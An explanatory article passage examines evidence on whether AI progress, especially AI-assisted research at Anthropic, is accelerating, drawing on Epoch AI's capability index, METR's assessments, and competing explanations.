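Epoch AI stresses that the three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both are well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, because computers can check the answers. AI companies have also specifically tried to improve their models at both. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much, or at all.

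### An early alarm

Ho and colleagues also asked how soon their method could detect a future acceleration. In one set of simulations, 600 models appeared between 2020 and 2030, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. The researchers fitted two lines to the best models and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

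With realistic noise, the doubling was detected within two or three months. Raising the noise from half the realistic level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Whether progress became two, four or eight times as fast made little difference to detection time.

This speed came with many false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose the test is run 100 times, and progress has really doubled in speed in 20 of those cases. Even if the test catches all 20, it will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

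On the real data, the same method found a slope of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after, which is 1.95 times as steep. The method's alarm threshold was a doubling, so this increase would not have triggered it.

### When models outgrow the tests

By April 2026 the longest time horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. Without them, it has to extend the fitted curve beyond the task lengths it has tested.

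For example, suppose a suite's longest tasks are 20 tasks that each take people 16 hours, and a model completes 16 of them. If the odds of success fall by a factor of 2.7 with each doubling of length, these results imply a horizon of 42 hours. With one fewer success the horizon would be 34 hours, and with one more it would be 54. If the odds fell by a factor of only 1.8 per doubling, the original 16 successes would imply 82 hours. A few lucky runs or a small change to the curve could therefore look like months of progress.

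Time horizons are therefore of little use for judging whether progress sped up again during 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR paper by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI can add new benchmarks to the ECI as old ones become too easy, so the index has no fixed ceiling. But a new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate at first, because most models score near zero on it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. As results from better models come in, Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index, which can change earlier scores by a few points.

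This makes the latest readings difficult to interpret. If the index had risen by 14 points a year from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024, it would have reached about 165 by September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in that month, almost exactly on that trend. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, about seven points above the trend, which would put it half a year ahead. But this rests on one model, and some of the apparent jump may come from a new statistical method, which the index adopted on 4 November according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

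High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the ECI.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps to improve AI, as in the loop Altman described, progress should keep accelerating. The exceptions are if new improvements become harder to find at least as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, or if something else, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, holds the research back.

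Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI does. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work and a person approves the result. The share it led was 1% in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. Claude had fully automated none of the work.

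Claude also produced the ratings, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic compared a sample of them with its staff's judgements, and the two were identical 59% of the time. Two staff members agreed with each other only 35% of the time, so the categories are evidently hard to apply.

Even perfect ratings would not measure the speed of research. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest as before, the work as a whole is 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. If f is 26%, that is only 1.35 times as fast, assuming that the shares represent working time. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's code output argued similarly that if researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, and code is useless without that other work, then instant coding can at most double what they produce.

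The staff's own estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. The company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast, which would happen if AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged.

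METR has long distrusted such estimates. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but in February it reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thought developers were probably faster than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

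Until the autumn, measured results looked less dramatic than these reports. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. The rate of improvement therefore rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

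METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infers that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.

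The confirmation came 13 months after the change. Outsiders would have needed longer, because part of the evidence came from three models that Anthropic finished between July and October and had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi writes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the trend. Estimates of the speed-up rose as newer models were included. Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Its report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

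Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR saw two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case some of its later speed was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, 1.4 is too low because the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to these benchmarks, which inflated their scores.

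METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast, and that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. If anyone chose October 2025 because the graph seemed to bend there, the stated interval is too narrow. Beaulieu's test of global warming similarly needed a stricter threshold because the date of any change was not known in advance.

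Other researchers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify and promises an analysis by Anthropic itself.

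Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed it. Even with the internal data, the two organisations disagreed four months later about whether the models had reached the threshold.

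### A second speed-up, or the first one arriving late?

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The ECI's acceleration in 2024 came largely from OpenAI, which then led the field. Progress at Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the field as a whole is not moving four times as fast as in 2023.

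OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 is usually attributed to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Hardly anyone credits AI assistants, which were not good enough yet. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up should have a different cause, when Anthropic could have adopted the same improvement in training on a large scale a year later.

This explanation fits the public data well and is compatible with METR's remark about other causes in late 2025. One difficulty is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the company's progress sped up, though it may not have used the method on a large scale until later. The explanation also implies that the faster pace should now stay roughly constant. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, in which case the pace should keep rising.

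A change of leader can also make revenue growth look like a general acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Total growth rose mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. It would stay near tenfold only if Anthropic kept growing at its previous rate despite its larger size.

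### What would settle it

Anthropic's recent gains could be a one-off step before a return to the old pace, the start of a faster but steady trend, or the start of a continuing acceleration. The table shows how many points Anthropic's models would gain on its index after October 2026 in each case. The first two columns use METR's slopes of 15 and 29 points a year, and the last assumes that the pace starts at 29 and doubles every year.

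| Time after October 2026 | One-off step | Steady faster trend | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 months | 15 | 29 | 42 |
| 24 months | 30 | 58 | 126 |

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Gemini 3 Pro had an uncertainty range about seven points wide. If Anthropic's scores are equally uncertain, a return to the old pace should be visible after six months to a year. After six months, a steady faster trend and a continuing acceleration would differ by only about three points, so telling them apart would take until about October 2027. A stronger feedback loop would show sooner. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project's model of such a loop produces 60 to 75 points of progress during 2027, equal to four to five years at the old pace, compared with about two years' worth if the present pace holds.

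Comparisons between companies could help before then. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time once its researchers rely on AI to the same extent, but nostalgebraist's explanation gives no reason to expect this. Results on messier tasks would also help, because better training on checkable problems would raise benchmark scores without necessarily improving other work.

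Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Steady fourfold growth could help Anthropic overtake a rival without speeding up, but it would not explain a break in the trend in late 2025. If spending starts to grow faster, a steeper trend line will no longer be good evidence that AI is doing more of the research.
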